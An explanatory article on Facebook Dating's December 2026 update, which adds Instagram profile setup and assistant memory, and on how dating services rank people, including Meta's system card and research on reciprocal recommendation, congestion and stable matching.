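# Facebook Dating's December 2026 update: Instagram profiles and AI matching

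## What Facebook Dating is and what Meta announced

Facebook Dating is a free dating service inside the Facebook mobile app. Meta, which owns Facebook and the photo-sharing app Instagram, offers it in the United States and more than 50 countries. Adults with a Facebook account can opt in, create a dating profile separate from their ordinary Facebook profile, and browse the dating profiles of other people who have opted in.

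On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that people can now use their Instagram account when setting up a dating profile. Meta also announced additions to the dating assistant, an AI chat tool inside the service that takes requests in ordinary language and suggests people, profile changes and date ideas. The assistant now has a long-term memory, quizzes are coming, and voice conversations should follow "soon".

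### How a newcomer uses it

Facebook Dating has no separate app. According to Android Authority, a technology site, users open the Facebook app, tap the menu button at the top right, find Dating under "All shortcuts" and tap "Get Started". They then confirm some personal details, pick the gender of the people they want to meet and confirm a location. When the service launched in the US in 2019, it also had fields for height, religion, job title and education, and questions such as "What's your perfect day?" (Mangalindan, 2019, *Facebook Debuts Online Dating In the U.S., Challenging Match.com and Tinder*). The Instagram half of the December update is part of these setup steps, which the industry calls onboarding.

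Once a user has created a profile, the service shows them other people's profiles. At the US launch, users could tap a heart button to like someone, comment on their profile, or pass. If the other person liked them back or answered the comment, the two became a match and could chat. Users could express interest in up to 100 people a day.

The chat is separate from Messenger, Meta's general messaging app. *It's Facebook Official, Dating Is Here* (Sharp, 2019), the launch post by the service's product manager, listed a ban on sending photos, links, payments or videos in messages among the service's safety protections. Sharp also promised that activity in Dating would not appear on the rest of Facebook. In November 2021, Meta added a notice to the post warning that some of its information had changed, so the launch rules show how Meta designed the service but may not match today's settings.

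Facebook Dating still follows its original rule of not suggesting a user's current Facebook friends. It suggests strangers and, if the user allows it, friends of friends. At the US launch, the one way around this was an optional feature called Secret Crush, which let a user list up to nine Facebook friends or Instagram followers. Anyone on the list who also used Dating was notified that somebody had a crush on them, but learned who it was only if they listed that person too. Users could also choose to see people from Facebook groups they belonged to or events they had attended, which made them visible to those people as well.

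### From 2018 to the dating assistant

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the service on May 1, 2018 at F8, the company's annual developer conference, in San Jose, California. He pitched it to people looking for long-term relationships, not casual flings (Vanian, *Facebook Is Getting Into the Dating Business*, 2018). To make the case for it, he told the audience that some 200 million people on Facebook listed themselves as single (BBC, *Facebook F8*, 2018).

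At the time, the company was in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users without their consent. Zuckerberg said his staff had designed the dating service with privacy in mind from the beginning. Mangalindan attributes several of its features to concern about privacy, including the separate profile, the separate chat and the choice of whether to meet friends of friends.

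Facebook Dating launched first in Colombia, in September 2018. Users could not yet swipe, as they do on Tinder, to accept or reject a profile, and Fortune (2018) described the lack of swiping as a key difference from rival services. Facebook Dating launched in the US on September 5, 2019, when it was already running in 19 other countries, most of them in South America and Southeast Asia. Meta planned to bring it to Europe by early 2020.

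At the US launch, Sharp wrote that Facebook Dating "isn't about swiping". Users could already add Instagram posts to their dating profiles then, so the 2026 update deepens a seven-year-old link between the two apps.

By 2025 Meta had dropped its stance on swiping, and its instructions for the service told users how to swipe through profiles. That September, in *Facebook Dating Adds Features to Address Swipe Fatigue*, Meta announced two features meant to relieve "swipe fatigue", the weariness of judging many profiles one at a time. Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Is Adding AI to Facebook Dating* that the announcement came on a Monday, which makes it September 22.

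The first feature was the dating assistant, which Meta said would appear in the Matches tab and roll out gradually in the US and Canada. Most dating services have filters for age, height or education. The assistant lets a user type a request instead, such as Meta's example, "Find me a Brooklyn girl in tech". In *Meta's Facebook introduced a dating AI bot to alleviate 'swipe fatigue,'* Neha Kumar, a product manager for the service, gave Paoli (2025) the fuller example of a Brooklyn girl who loves live music, cats and museums. The second feature, Meet Cute, automatically pairs a user with one surprise match, weekly at launch. The user can start chatting or unmatch, and can turn the feature off.

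### The update of December 2, 2026

Meta announced the update in a post on its news site, and WebWire's *Build Your Facebook Dating Profile With Instagram* reproduces the text. The items in the post are at different stages, which is easy to miss.

| Item | What it adds | Status, in Meta's wording | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram photos | A setup step for connecting Instagram and choosing photos from it | Available ("now") | Meta does not say |
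| Suggested interests | A setup step with a list of interests to edit, drawn from Facebook and Instagram activity | Available ("we've added") | Meta does not say |
| Long-term memory | The assistant keeps preferences and context from one conversation to the next | Available ("you can now") | Meta does not say |
| Quizzes | Questions about lifestyle and relationship goals, for the assistant's use | Launching ("we're launching"), no date | Meta does not say |
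| Voice conversations | Talking to the assistant aloud | Still to come ("soon"), no date | Meta does not say |

Memory may not be available to every user yet. In the body of the post, Meta describes it as something users have now, but the summary at the top lists memory, quizzes and voice as three improvements that "we're rolling out". Technology companies often switch a feature on for some accounts before others, so a user who finds no memory page under Dating Settings, where Meta says it should be, may just not have received it yet.

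Users can also show their Instagram grid (the page of photos and videos they have posted on Instagram) on their dating profile. Meta writes in the post that this "remains" a separate control, so users make this choice separately from choosing a few Instagram photos during setup. The word "remains" also suggests that the grid control existed before December.

The announcement is vaguest about where the new features are available. Meta says the whole service covers the US and more than 50 countries, but it does not list countries for any of the new features. The only places it mentions for the assistant are the US and Canada, where it counts the tool's daily users and which were also the two countries in the 2025 rollout. Memory, quizzes and voice are parts of the assistant, so they will probably appear in those two countries first. The Instagram photos and suggested interests belong to the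 setup process, which new users go through in every country, so Meta could be offering them everywhere or in only a few places.

Android Authority, for example, lists the United Kingdom among the countries with Facebook Dating, but Meta's announcement does not mention the country. KBY Technologies' *Facebook Dating Adds Instagram Photos and AI Memory*, published on December 6, could not establish whether British users had any of the new features, even though Meta had updated its post on December 3. It advised readers to open the app and check.

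### What "AI matching" refers to

Meta's post describes new information that users can supply and new features for the assistant. It does not use the phrase "AI matching", but the trade publication Social Media Today began a subheading with "New AI matching" in *Meta announces AI upgrades to Facebook Dating* (Hutchinson, 2026). Readers could easily take this to mean that Meta had built a new system for matching people or added AI to the service for the first time, neither of which Meta announced.

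AI was choosing and ordering profiles well before December 2026. Meta explains how its ranking systems work in public documents it calls system cards. It last updated the card for Dating, *Facebook Dating AI system*, on March 7, 2025, more than six months before the assistant existed.

Ranking means putting candidates in order by a score. In Facebook Dating, the score predicts how likely the user is to like a profile or end up in conversation with the person. As a hypothetical example, if the system estimates a 30 percent chance that a user will like Ana's profile and a 10 percent chance that they will like Maria's, and nothing else differs, Ana's comes first. The score doesn't measure whether two people would be happy together, although the word "match" can suggest that it does.

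A signal is a piece of information used to make such a prediction. Signals include the age range a user has set, the Pages they follow on Facebook, and the kinds of profiles they have liked before. Some signals come from other users, such as how often they like or pass on the same profile.

The assistant needs a different kind of AI, a large language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text to interpret and write ordinary language. This is the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some part of the assistant has to turn a written request, such as one for somebody who likes live music and cats, into something the service can search for. According to the news aggregator Briefly's *Why Facebook thinks AI can help you land better dates*, the 2025 version of the assistant used Llama, Meta's family of language models. Meta doesn't name a model in its 2025 or 2026 announcement,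 and it may have changed models since the 2025 version.

A ranking system can give different results because someone has rebuilt the model or because the same model is receiving different signals. Meta did not announce a rebuilt model in the December update. The system card partly supports the second possibility, since it lists the number and quality of photos on a profile, and how complete the profile is, among the signals that influence one of the predictions. A newcomer who adds six Instagram photos and a list of interests therefore changes the signals available to the existing system, without any need for a new model.

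It is less clear whether Instagram activity, such as the accounts a person follows, has become a signal that affects whom they see on Dating. In the card, Meta lists Facebook activity, such as friend requests and likes in the Feed, and does not mention Instagram. But the card is older than the update, and Meta warns in it that the signals change frequently. Hutchinson writes that connecting Instagram provides "expanded data for matching", while Meta describes the connection as a way to build a profile.

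It is also unclear whether the assistant's memory shapes only the answers it gives or also affects the profiles a user sees when not using the assistant. Meta closes by claiming that the new features together give Facebook Dating "a richer understanding of what matters to you" and that this will lead to better matches, but does not explain how.

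## How Facebook Dating ranks and pairs people

Meta's system card is the main official account of how Facebook Dating chooses profiles. A copy saved on May 30, 2026 was still dated March 2025, and no newer version has turned up since.

The Dating card covers which profiles a user sees in ordinary browsing and in what order. Meta explains in its guide to system cards that each card describes a single AI system and that several systems may work together in one product. The assistant and Meet Cute may therefore run on systems that the Dating card doesn't cover.

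### From a pool of profiles to an ordered list

In the card, Meta describes the process as a sequence of steps:

1. The system gathers profiles of people who might interest the user. It leaves out the user's current Facebook friends and anyone the user has blocked on Facebook.
2. It considers signals about those profiles, such as the gender, location and age the user has asked for, or the hometown and college that people have put on their profiles.
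3. It scores each profile by how likely the user is to like it or have a conversation with the person, then puts the profiles in order of score.
4. It filters out profiles the user may not want to see, for example because they are incomplete or don't fit the user's preferences. It also excludes friends and blocked people a second time.
5. "Integrity processes" determine which integrity measures, if any, the results need.

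Meta gives no examples of integrity measures in the card. The company generally uses "integrity" for its work against fake accounts, scams and other rule-breaking, so these measures probably hold back suspicious profiles.

Meta lists a user's preferences as both a filter and a signal for ranking, and the signal includes how well a profile fits preferences for age, height and education. If the filter removed every profile outside the user's age range, fit with that range would hardly affect the order of the rest. This suggests that some preferences aren't strict limits. A man who asks for women aged 27 to 35 might still see a 36-year-old with a high score. Meta doesn't say which preferences are strict.

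### The three predictions and their signals

Meta names three predictions in the card: how likely the user is to exchange messages with a person, to spend time looking at their profile, and to like it. Each has its own list of signals, although the lists overlap. Meta describes them as "some of the significant" predictions and signals, so there are others.

| Signal | Exchanging messages | Time spent looking | Liking |
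|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of profiles the user has liked or interacted with before, such as photos, age or colleges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many likes and passes the user sends | Yes, and messages | Yes, over the past day | Yes |
| How often other people like or pass on the profile | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| How often other people exchange messages with the profile | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
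| How well the profile fits the user's preference settings | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| The user's Facebook activity | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| How much time the user spends looking at profiles | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Number, quality and contents of the profile's photos | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| How complete the profile is, including the length of the bio | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

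Facebook activity includes friend requests, the Pages and profiles a user follows, and what they like and comment on in their Feed. Meta doesn't explain how this activity helps predict whether someone will like a dating profile. A plausible reason is that people who follow similar Pages tend to like similar dating profiles, and a model can learn such patterns from past likes.

Some signals describe only the user, so they are the same for every candidate. For example, a user who likes almost everybody will probably like any given profile. That fact alone can't move one profile above another, but it can change how much the other signals matter.

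It is unclear what the system does with its prediction of looking time. Meta says the ranking scores depend on the chance of a conversation or a like, and doesn't mention looking time. This matters for the Instagram update because Meta lists the number of photos and the completeness of a profile only under looking time. If that prediction doesn't feed into the score, adding six photos could help a profile less than the card seems to imply. Photos could still help, because the photos on profiles a user has liked before count towards all three predictions.

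Meta also has not published how it combines the predictions into one score, and the same predictions can produce different rankings depending on how they are weighted. Suppose the system gives Ana a 30 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a conversation, and gives Maria 20 percent and 10 percent. If Meta simply added the two chances, Ana would come first, with 0.35 against 0.30. If it counted a conversation three times as heavily as a like, Maria would come first, with 0.50 against 0.45.

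### What users can change

Users can influence the order. Choosing "Show more" or "Show less" on a profile raises or lowers its score and the scores of similar profiles. Changing the preferences for age, height or distance affects both the signals and the filter. The system uses past likes and passes to predict future likes, and after a pass it "won't recommend certain profiles". Meta doesn't say whether that means only the profile the user passed on or similar ones too. Users can also block or report a profile.

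The "Not sorted" option goes further by showing profiles in random order. Meta doesn't say whether the filters still apply there. Users could compare the two views to get a rough idea of what the ranking does, although Meta warns that the options in the card may not be available to everyone.

None of the controls in the card turns off Facebook activity as a signal. Users also can't make the system give more weight to conversations than to likes.

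### Why the other person's interest matters

Dating services make what researchers call reciprocal recommendations, which succeed only if both people are interested. A service that recommends films, by contrast, only has to predict what the viewer will enjoy, and it can recommend the same film to millions of people.

Palomares, Porcel and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, that recommending people doesn't always require mutual interest. Twitter could suggest accounts to follow without considering whether their owners would follow back. Reciprocal recommender systems usually predict each person's interest in the other separately, then combine the two numbers into a single score for the pair.

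Suppose A is looking for a partner and the service has two candidates, B and C. It predicts A's interest in B at 0.9, but B's interest in A at only 0.1. A and C are each interested in the other at 0.5. There are several ways to score the pairs:

| Way of scoring | A and B | A and C | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided: A's interest only | 0.9 | 0.5 | B |
| Average: (p + q) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
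| Product: p × q | 0.09 | 0.25 | C |
| Harmonic mean: 2pq / (p + q) | 0.18 | 0.5 | C |

Here p is A's interest in the candidate and q is the candidate's interest in A. One-sided ranking puts B at the top, and A will probably send a like that B ignores. The ordinary average of p and q doesn't solve this, because A's strong interest makes up for B's lack of it.

If p and q are the chances that each person would like the other, and the two decisions are independent, then the product p × q is the chance that both say yes. The harmonic mean isn't a probability, but it stays close to the lower of the two numbers and so penalizes one-sided interest more heavily. The two formulas can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. For a pair at 0.9 and 0.2, the product is 0.18, slightly more than the 0.16 for a pair at 0.4 and 0.4, but the harmonic mean is 0.33 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second.

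Meta's card only partly shows whether Facebook Dating works this way. An exchange of messages, unlike a like, depends on both people, so a good prediction of messages has to reflect the candidate's behavior too. One listed signal, how often other people exchange messages with the same profile, reflects that behavior in a general way. A model could learn from it that B rarely replies to anyone. But Meta lists no signal that would show whether B is likely to be interested in A in particular, such as B's own preferences or the kinds of people B has liked. The lists are incomplete, so the system may well use such signals without Meta having documented them.

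### From RECON to separate predictions

One of the best-known early systems for reciprocal recommendation in dating was RECON, which Luiz Pizzato and colleagues presented in 2010. It infers users' preferences from whom they have messaged, as well as from what they say they want. Suppose a man has messaged ten women, of whom seven were aged 25 to 29 and four had a degree. A 27-year-old woman with a degree scores 0.7 for age and 0.4 for education, for an average of 0.55. RECON then scores him the same way, based on the men she has messaged, and takes the harmonic mean of the two scores.

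*Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2015) tested RECON against newer methods on data from Baihe, a large Chinese dating site for heterosexual users. The data included the profiles and message records of 200,000 people who registered in November 2011. The records show why one-sided ranking does badly in dating. Women replied to only 9.5 percent of the men who contacted them, and men replied to 17.9 percent of the women who contacted them. In their first eight weeks, women received an average of 35 messages and men received 7.

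RECON sorts ages into groups such as 20–24 and 25–29, so it treats a 24-year-old and a 25-year-old as different. Among other changes, Xia and colleagues measured the gap in years instead, and this small change alone made the recommendations clearly better.

Their larger change was to use collaborative filtering, which looks for patterns in who contacts whom and can ignore what the profiles contain. Two men count as similar in taste if they message the same women. If they have messaged three women in total, and only one of them heard from both men, their similarity is one third. Two women count as similar in attractiveness if the same men message them. The researchers built four versions of the method by combining these measures for both people in a pair.

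The researchers trained each method on users' first ten days of activity and checked its recommendations against what the same users did afterwards. The test included the 24,602 men and 8,250 women who had been active enough. The four collaborative methods did better than RECON, the repaired version of RECON and an earlier collaborative method called HCF. The researchers suggest that attributes are a weak guide because most users share the common ones, such as being single and in their twenties.

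The best version for predicting whom men would contact used only the man's interest in the woman and her attractiveness to him. Its lead shrank when the researchers counted only contacts that led to a reply. As with A's two candidates, a method that is good at predicting whom someone will approach can be less good at predicting who will reply.

These results are modest in absolute terms. On average, the collaborative methods placed the people a user later exchanged messages with 30 to 50 percent of the way down the list, compared with about 50 percent for a random order. The test also penalized every method by counting a good suggestion as a failure if the user had never come across that person on the site.

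Recent systems usually split the work into two stages. Machine-learning models first predict what each person will do, and a separate procedure then turns the predictions into lists. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, describe how this works at CoupLink, a Japanese dating service with more than 1.5 million cumulative users. CoupLink predicts four things about a pair:

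- whether the person receiving the suggestion will log in
- whether they will like the candidate
- whether the candidate will log in
- whether the candidate will like them back.

The chance of a match is the product of the four chances, as in A's example, but with an allowance for people who have stopped using the app. The models are decision trees that CoupLink retrains daily on registration details and past activity. Sekiya and colleagues measured how well each model separates people who will do something from people who won't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model for the first like scored 0.906 and the model for the like back scored 0.800, so the candidate's response is harder to predict even with modern methods.

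They also simulated a market of 1,000 people on each side. Ranking by the chance of a like produced 4.18 likes and 0.22 matches per person per day. Ranking by the chance of a match produced 3.53 likes and 0.35 matches, about 60 percent more matches from the same predictions. Meta's score includes both likes and conversations, so how it weights them could matter a good deal.

Dating services can also use language models to find out what people want. *NBQ* (2026) proposes a method in which a chatbot holds two conversations with each user, one about the user and one about the partner they hope to find. A language model condenses each conversation into a short profile and removes quirks of phrasing that have nothing to do with compatibility. The system then turns the profiles into numbers and compares each person's wishes with the other person's description, since the scoring still has to be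 mutual.

### When everyone sees the same people

A good score for each pair doesn't guarantee good lists for everybody. If 100 people have the same taste and each sees ten profiles, the same ten profiles appear on all 100 lists. Those ten people get more likes than they can answer, most of the people who liked them get no reply, and nobody sees the other candidates.

Tastes in real life are partly shared and partly individual. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) simulates both kinds of taste in a market with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other. It compares one-sided ranking and the product formula with two methods that plan all the lists together, one of which aims for as many matches as possible and the other for a fair distribution of opportunities.

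| Method | Expected matches, purely individual tastes | Expected matches, 80 percent shared taste |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided ranking | 78.9 | 75.3 |
| Product of both interests | 132.9 | 81.0 |
| Whole market, most matches | 136.4 | 90.5 |
| Whole market, fairness | 136.0 | 79.6 |

When tastes were purely individual, the product formula produced 68 percent more matches than one-sided ranking, and planning the whole market added little. When people mostly agreed on who was attractive, the product formula produced only 8 percent more, because it kept recommending the same popular people to everyone. Planning the whole market then added another 12 percent.

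The method that maximized matches was also unfair. The researchers counted cases of "envy," in which one person would have been better off with another person's place in everybody's lists. With 80 percent shared taste, there were about 1,729 cases on the larger side of the market. The fair method left about two, but it produced 12 percent fewer matches. A dating service has to decide how to weigh fairness against the number of matches.

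The gap was smaller on real data. Tomita and Yokoyama also used records from 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating service to estimate who would like whom. In one version of this test, one-sided ranking gave about 60 expected matches, the product formula 106 and the match-maximizing method 111. The simple product formula therefore gave most of the increase in matches, at least in this small group, which the researchers had chosen because its members interacted with each other unusually often.

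The simplest way to correct the crowding is to make suggestions mutual, so that if the service shows A to B, it must also show B to A. Someone who looks at ten profiles then appears to only ten people, however popular they are. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) discusses this rule and its main weakness, which is that the least popular users may still appear to nobody.

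Another way is to limit how much attention each person receives. Sekiya and colleagues limit expected likes or matches, because users notice how many likes they get but can't see how many lists they are on. Once a popular person reaches the limit, the system suggests someone else.

To judge the results, they discounted matches with overloaded people. If someone forms several matches on the same day, the researchers assume that only one of them, picked at random, can develop further, and they call this an effective date. For a person who expects μ matches a day, each match is worth

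(1 − e^−μ) / μ

of a full one. With one expected match a day, each counts for 0.63. With five, each counts for only 0.20. In the simulated market, a simple limit of 40 appearances per person cut the number of matches by about 5 percent but raised the number of effective dates by about 5 percent. Limits on expected likes or matches did better still in their simulations.

They then tested the method on real CoupLink users in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, with two other regions for comparison. People sent and received more likes, and likes and matches were more evenly spread. But across all users, the chance of getting a match barely changed, and messaging after a match went down.

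Sekiya and colleagues trace this to the 0.1 percent of daily records with the most extreme popularity. The people in those records attracted large numbers of likes that almost never led to a conversation. Without those records, the chance of a match and the number of effective dates both rose. This explanation is reasonable, but the improvement depends on leaving those records out. The number of effective dates is also calculated using an assumption about overload, and is not a count of couples who got on well.

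A limit can also frustrate the person looking at the list, who may see less suitable people so that others get a turn. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, tries to avoid this by including competition in each person's own chances. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Start with any set of lists and calculate how many likes each person would receive from them.
2. For each user, estimate the chance of a match with every candidate, allowing for rivals the candidate would prefer.
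3. Give each user the list that is best for them under those conditions.
4. Recalculate the competition and repeat until the lists stop changing. If they go round in circles, keep the set that produced the most expected matches.

This method moves very popular candidates down a user's list because the user has little chance with them, so the service doesn't need to impose a quota. In simulations based on the behavior of about 1,000 users of each gender on a dating platform, Tomita found that it produced over 10 percent more expected matches than the other methods that give each user one fixed list. Methods that choose among lists at random did slightly better in a test with 200 users of each gender, but they were too slow to run on the full group. These matches were simulated, and real users may respond differently.

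Dating services have already corrected for crowding. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), a paper about high school admissions in New York, cites Rios and colleagues (2023), who improved match rates in two dating markets by changing which profiles users saw over time. It also cites Huang and colleagues (2022), who made matching in a dating market more efficient by controlling what users learned about demand for other users.

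Meta doesn't mention any such correction in its card. For both likes and messages, the card lists how often other people respond to the same profile. A profile that many people like will probably get a higher score with the next user too, so this signal could add to crowding unless something else in the system counteracts it. At the US launch, each person could send at most 100 likes a day, but this didn't limit how many a popular person could receive.

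### Meet Cute and one-to-one pairing

In ordinary browsing, two people match only after each likes the other, but Meet Cute connects people before either has chosen the other. Meta says its "personalized matching algorithm" chooses the pairs but does not explain how the algorithm works.

Choosing surprise matches is a different problem from ranking, because a popular person can appear on thousands of ranked lists, but if Meta gave thousands of users the same surprise match, that person would have thousands of new chats. The natural solution is to pair people one to one, so each person gets one partner for the week. Meta hasn't confirmed that it does this, and it may allow someone to have several surprise matches at once.

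One-to-one pairing forces the service to make trade-offs between users. Suppose A and B are waiting for a match, and X and Y are available. The service estimates the chance that each possible pair will choose to chat:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Pairing the two people with the highest chance of success first can lead to fewer successful matches overall. A and X have the highest chance, 0.6, but pairing them leaves B with Y at 0.1, for a total of 0.7 expected successes. If the service instead pairs A with Y and B with X, each pair has a chance of 0.5, and the total is 1.0.

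But A's and X's chances of success both fall from 0.6 to 0.5. If they knew about the alternatives and cared only about their own chances, both would rather leave their partners and be together. Economists call such a matching unstable. A matching is stable when no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they have.

In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure that always finds a stable matching between two separate groups if everyone can rank the people in the other group. Each person in one group proposes to their first choice. Each person in the other group keeps the best proposal so far and rejects the rest, and anyone rejected proposes to their next choice. The procedure is called deferred acceptance because no acceptance is final until the proposals stop.

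In the example, A and B both propose to X, since each has a better chance with X than with Y. X keeps A and turns B down. B then proposes to Y, who has no other offer and accepts. This pairs A with X and B with Y, the same result as taking the best pair first, with 0.7 expected successes.

Sekiya and colleagues prove that deferred acceptance and taking the best pair first give the same result whenever the two people in each pair rank each other by the same score. A large service can then sort all its possible pairs once and work down the list instead of simulating rounds of proposals. When the two sides rank by different scores, this shortcut no longer works, and the result can depend on which side proposes, because deferred acceptance produces the stable matching that is best for the proposing side.

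A dating service doesn't necessarily need stable matches. Gale and Shapley's condition matters most when people can see their alternatives and act on them. A and X don't know that the service considered pairing them, so they can't leave their partners for each other. Sekiya and colleagues likewise don't regard stability as essential in itself for recommendations in general. But a service that often gives people their second-best match to raise the total may leave its most sought-after users with worse matches than it could have offered, and they may turn the feature off.

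The choice between pairings matters less when matching is repeated. If matches come weekly, as they did at launch, the service could pair A with Y and B with X one week, then A with X and B with Y the next, for a total of 1.7 expected successes. The order wouldn't affect the total if everyone stayed available, but people who meet someone they like may stop looking. That possibility is a reason to start with the pairing that produces 1.0 expected successes.

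Facebook Dating also differs from the textbook case because its users don't all fall into two separate groups. Someone looking for a partner of the same gender is in the same pool as the people they might meet, and someone open to any gender could be paired with people in several pools. In a single pool, a stable matching may not exist. Suppose four people have these preferences: A likes B best, B likes C best, C likes A best, and all three put D last. Whichever of the three is paired with D is the favorite of one of the other two, and those two would leave their partners for each other. A stable matching does exist, even in a single pool, if the service uses one shared score for each pair and there are no ties. The service can find it by repeatedly pairing the two remaining people with the highest score.

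Meta has not published Meet Cute's pairing method, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it is designed to produce the highest total or stable pairs. It may instead use a simpler method, such as picking someone near the top of the user's ranked list and checking that the interest is likely to be mutual.

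## What connecting an Instagram account adds

A new Facebook Dating user can now build much of a profile from material already on Instagram. During onboarding, users can connect their Instagram account, choose photos from it and edit a list of suggested interests. They decide separately whether to show their Instagram grid.

### Setting up the profile

According to Meta's announcement, which WebWire reproduces, connecting Instagram is a step in onboarding, and users can then choose Instagram photos for their profile. Meta doesn't describe any automatic transfer of photos. If Leila picks four of her 600 photos, other users should see only those four.

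In the new Interests step, Meta suggests interests based on a user's activity on Facebook and Instagram. Users can change the list before using it. Suppose Meta suggests baking to a woman because she followed several bakeries while planning her sister's wedding. She can remove baking and add climbing, which she never posts about.

The setting for the grid is in Edit Profile, separate from these steps. KBY Technologies advises people to leave the grid off unless they want every public post to be "one tap away".

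| Step | What Leila decides | What other users see |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting Instagram | Whether to link the account | Nothing that Meta mentions |
| Choosing photos | Which Instagram photos to use | The photos she chose |
| Reviewing interests | Which suggestions to keep, change or remove | Probably the final list |
| Showing the grid | Whether to turn it on in Edit Profile | Her Instagram grid, if she turns it on |

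The third row includes "probably" because Meta describes the interests as part of a fuller profile but does not explicitly say that other users see them.

Meta also doesn't say in the announcement whether someone with a private Instagram account can show the grid, whether a photo stays on the dating profile after its owner deletes it from Instagram, or whether new posts appear in a shared grid automatically. If they do, the posts Leila makes for her friends will also go to strangers on Facebook Dating.

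Instagram usernames will reportedly stay hidden and unsearchable in Facebook Dating, but the evidence is thin. The technology site WinBuzzer attributes the claim to Bloomberg, and KBY Technologies repeats it from WinBuzzer while warning that it hasn't read the Bloomberg report. Meta's post doesn't mention usernames. The claim is plausible, though, because the service worked that way at its US launch. According to Axios' *Facebook's dating service finally hooks up with Instagram* (2019), Facebook hid the usernames of people who put Instagram photos on their dating profiles so that others couldn't find them on Instagram.

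### What users could already do in 2019

Much of the Instagram connection predates the announcement. Bloomberg News' *Facebook leans on Instagram to boost new dating service* (2019) described the US launch as the first time Facebook had linked users' profiles on the two apps. Fortune (2019) reported that people could import Instagram photos while setting up a dating profile, which is very close to what Meta presented as new in December 2026.

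Users could also put Instagram posts directly on their profiles. Facebook Dating later added support for Stories, the photos and short videos that normally disappear from Instagram after 24 hours. PYMNTS's *Facebook Dating Enhances Cross-App Integration* reported that users could add Stories from Facebook or Instagram to give potential partners more information than photos alone. Before the update, Business Insider still described linking Instagram as opt-in.

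Secret Crush used people's Instagram followers, not their posts. Its main limit, Axios pointed out, was that it couldn't reach Instagram followers who had no Facebook account. When Axios asked why the Instagram integration was so limited, Sharp said the company was focusing on people who wanted romantic relationships and had to design for the whole world, not one country.

| Instagram material | 2019 | December 2026 announcement |
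|---|---|---|
| Photos | Users could import them during setup | Users can choose them in a dedicated setup step |
| Posts | Users could show them on the profile | Users can show the whole grid |
| Stories | Added after the US launch | Not mentioned |
| Followers | Users could name them in Secret Crush | Not mentioned |
| Activity | No documented use | Meta uses it to suggest interests |

The last row shows the clearest change. In 2019, users brought over things they had made or people they had named. The Interests step uses Instagram activity, which may include things a person did without expecting a dating service to use them.

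The photo feature is old, but Facebook Dating now offers the Instagram connection during profile creation, so people who would never look for it in the settings will see it. Meta hasn't published how many users linked their accounts before the change, so there is no way to tell how many more will do so now.

### Why new users are hard to match

Making good suggestions for a new user is difficult. Researchers call this the cold start problem. When Leila joins a dating service, it hasn't seen which profiles she likes or how people respond to hers, so it has little basis for choosing which profiles to show her or who should see hers.

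Most of the signals in Meta's system card depend on this kind of history, such as past likes, passes and messages, and those signals are all empty for Leila. The collaborative methods that Xia and colleagues tested have the same weakness because they rely on past contacts.

Outside information helps most when someone has just joined, because few people have seen their profile. Suppose five people have seen Leila's profile and two have liked it, a rate of 40 percent. Nora has been on the service for months, and 100 of the 500 people who saw her profile liked it, a rate of 20 percent. Leila's rate is higher, but two likes could easily be luck, so her rate is a less reliable estimate of the chance that a typical viewer will like her profile.

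A common solution is to start with a guess and let real responses gradually replace it:

estimate = (likes + k × p) / (views + k)

Here p is the starting guess, and k is the number of views it counts as. If p is 10 percent and k is 50 for everyone, Leila's estimate is (2 + 5) / 55, or about 13 percent. Nora's is (100 + 5) / 550, or about 19 percent, so Nora comes first.

Now suppose something in Leila's photos or interests leads the service to start her at 20 percent instead. Her estimate rises to (2 + 10) / 55, or about 22 percent, and she moves ahead of Nora. The same change in Nora's starting guess would raise her estimate by only one point, from 19 to 20 percent, because 500 people have already responded to her. A misleading starting guess also does the most harm early on, when there are few responses to correct it.

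These numbers are invented, and Meta hasn't said that it uses this formula. A service can also deal with cold start without outside information, by showing a newcomer to a varied group of people and learning from their reactions. The drawback is that some of those people will see a profile that doesn't suit them.

### Two ways Instagram could help

The simpler effect is on people viewing the profile, who get more to judge and more to write about in a first message from four recent photos and a list of interests than from a single photo. This could help Leila even if the ranking system ignored Instagram completely. Meta documents this use and claims that richer profiles do better, but gives no figures.

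A fuller profile can also affect the ranking indirectly. If Leila's photos attract more likes, those likes become part of her history, and the system can learn from them as it can from anyone else's.

The other possibility is that Instagram gives the ranking system additional signals from the start. The system already uses profile photos, and Meta doesn't distinguish photos by source in the card, so the photos Leila chooses should count like any others. The interests she keeps could count towards her profile's completeness and might help the system find people who share them.

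Her Instagram activity could reveal much more. The climbing accounts she follows, for example, could help predict whose profiles she will like before she has liked any on Dating. Engineers call this cross-domain recommendation because behavior in one service helps predict behavior in another. Meta already uses Facebook activity as a signal, so adding Instagram would be a small technical step.

Meta hasn't said whether it has taken that step, beyond promising a "richer understanding" of users. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation's review *Facebook Dating* (2024) quotes Meta's general privacy policy, which listed "content you create or interact with across Facebook and Instagram" among the information Meta uses to decide what to show people. That wording is broad enough to include dating profiles, but the policy covers Meta's products as a whole and doesn't show what the Dating system does.

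Meta has left several things undisclosed that would make a real difference to Leila:

- Which Instagram activity does Meta count? Following an account, liking a post and pausing on a video are very different signs of interest.
- If she removes baking from the list, does the ranking system also stop treating her as somebody who likes baking?
- Would she get suggestions based on Instagram even if she skipped the step that connects it? Meta may be able to link the two accounts already, through a shared settings area called Accounts Center.
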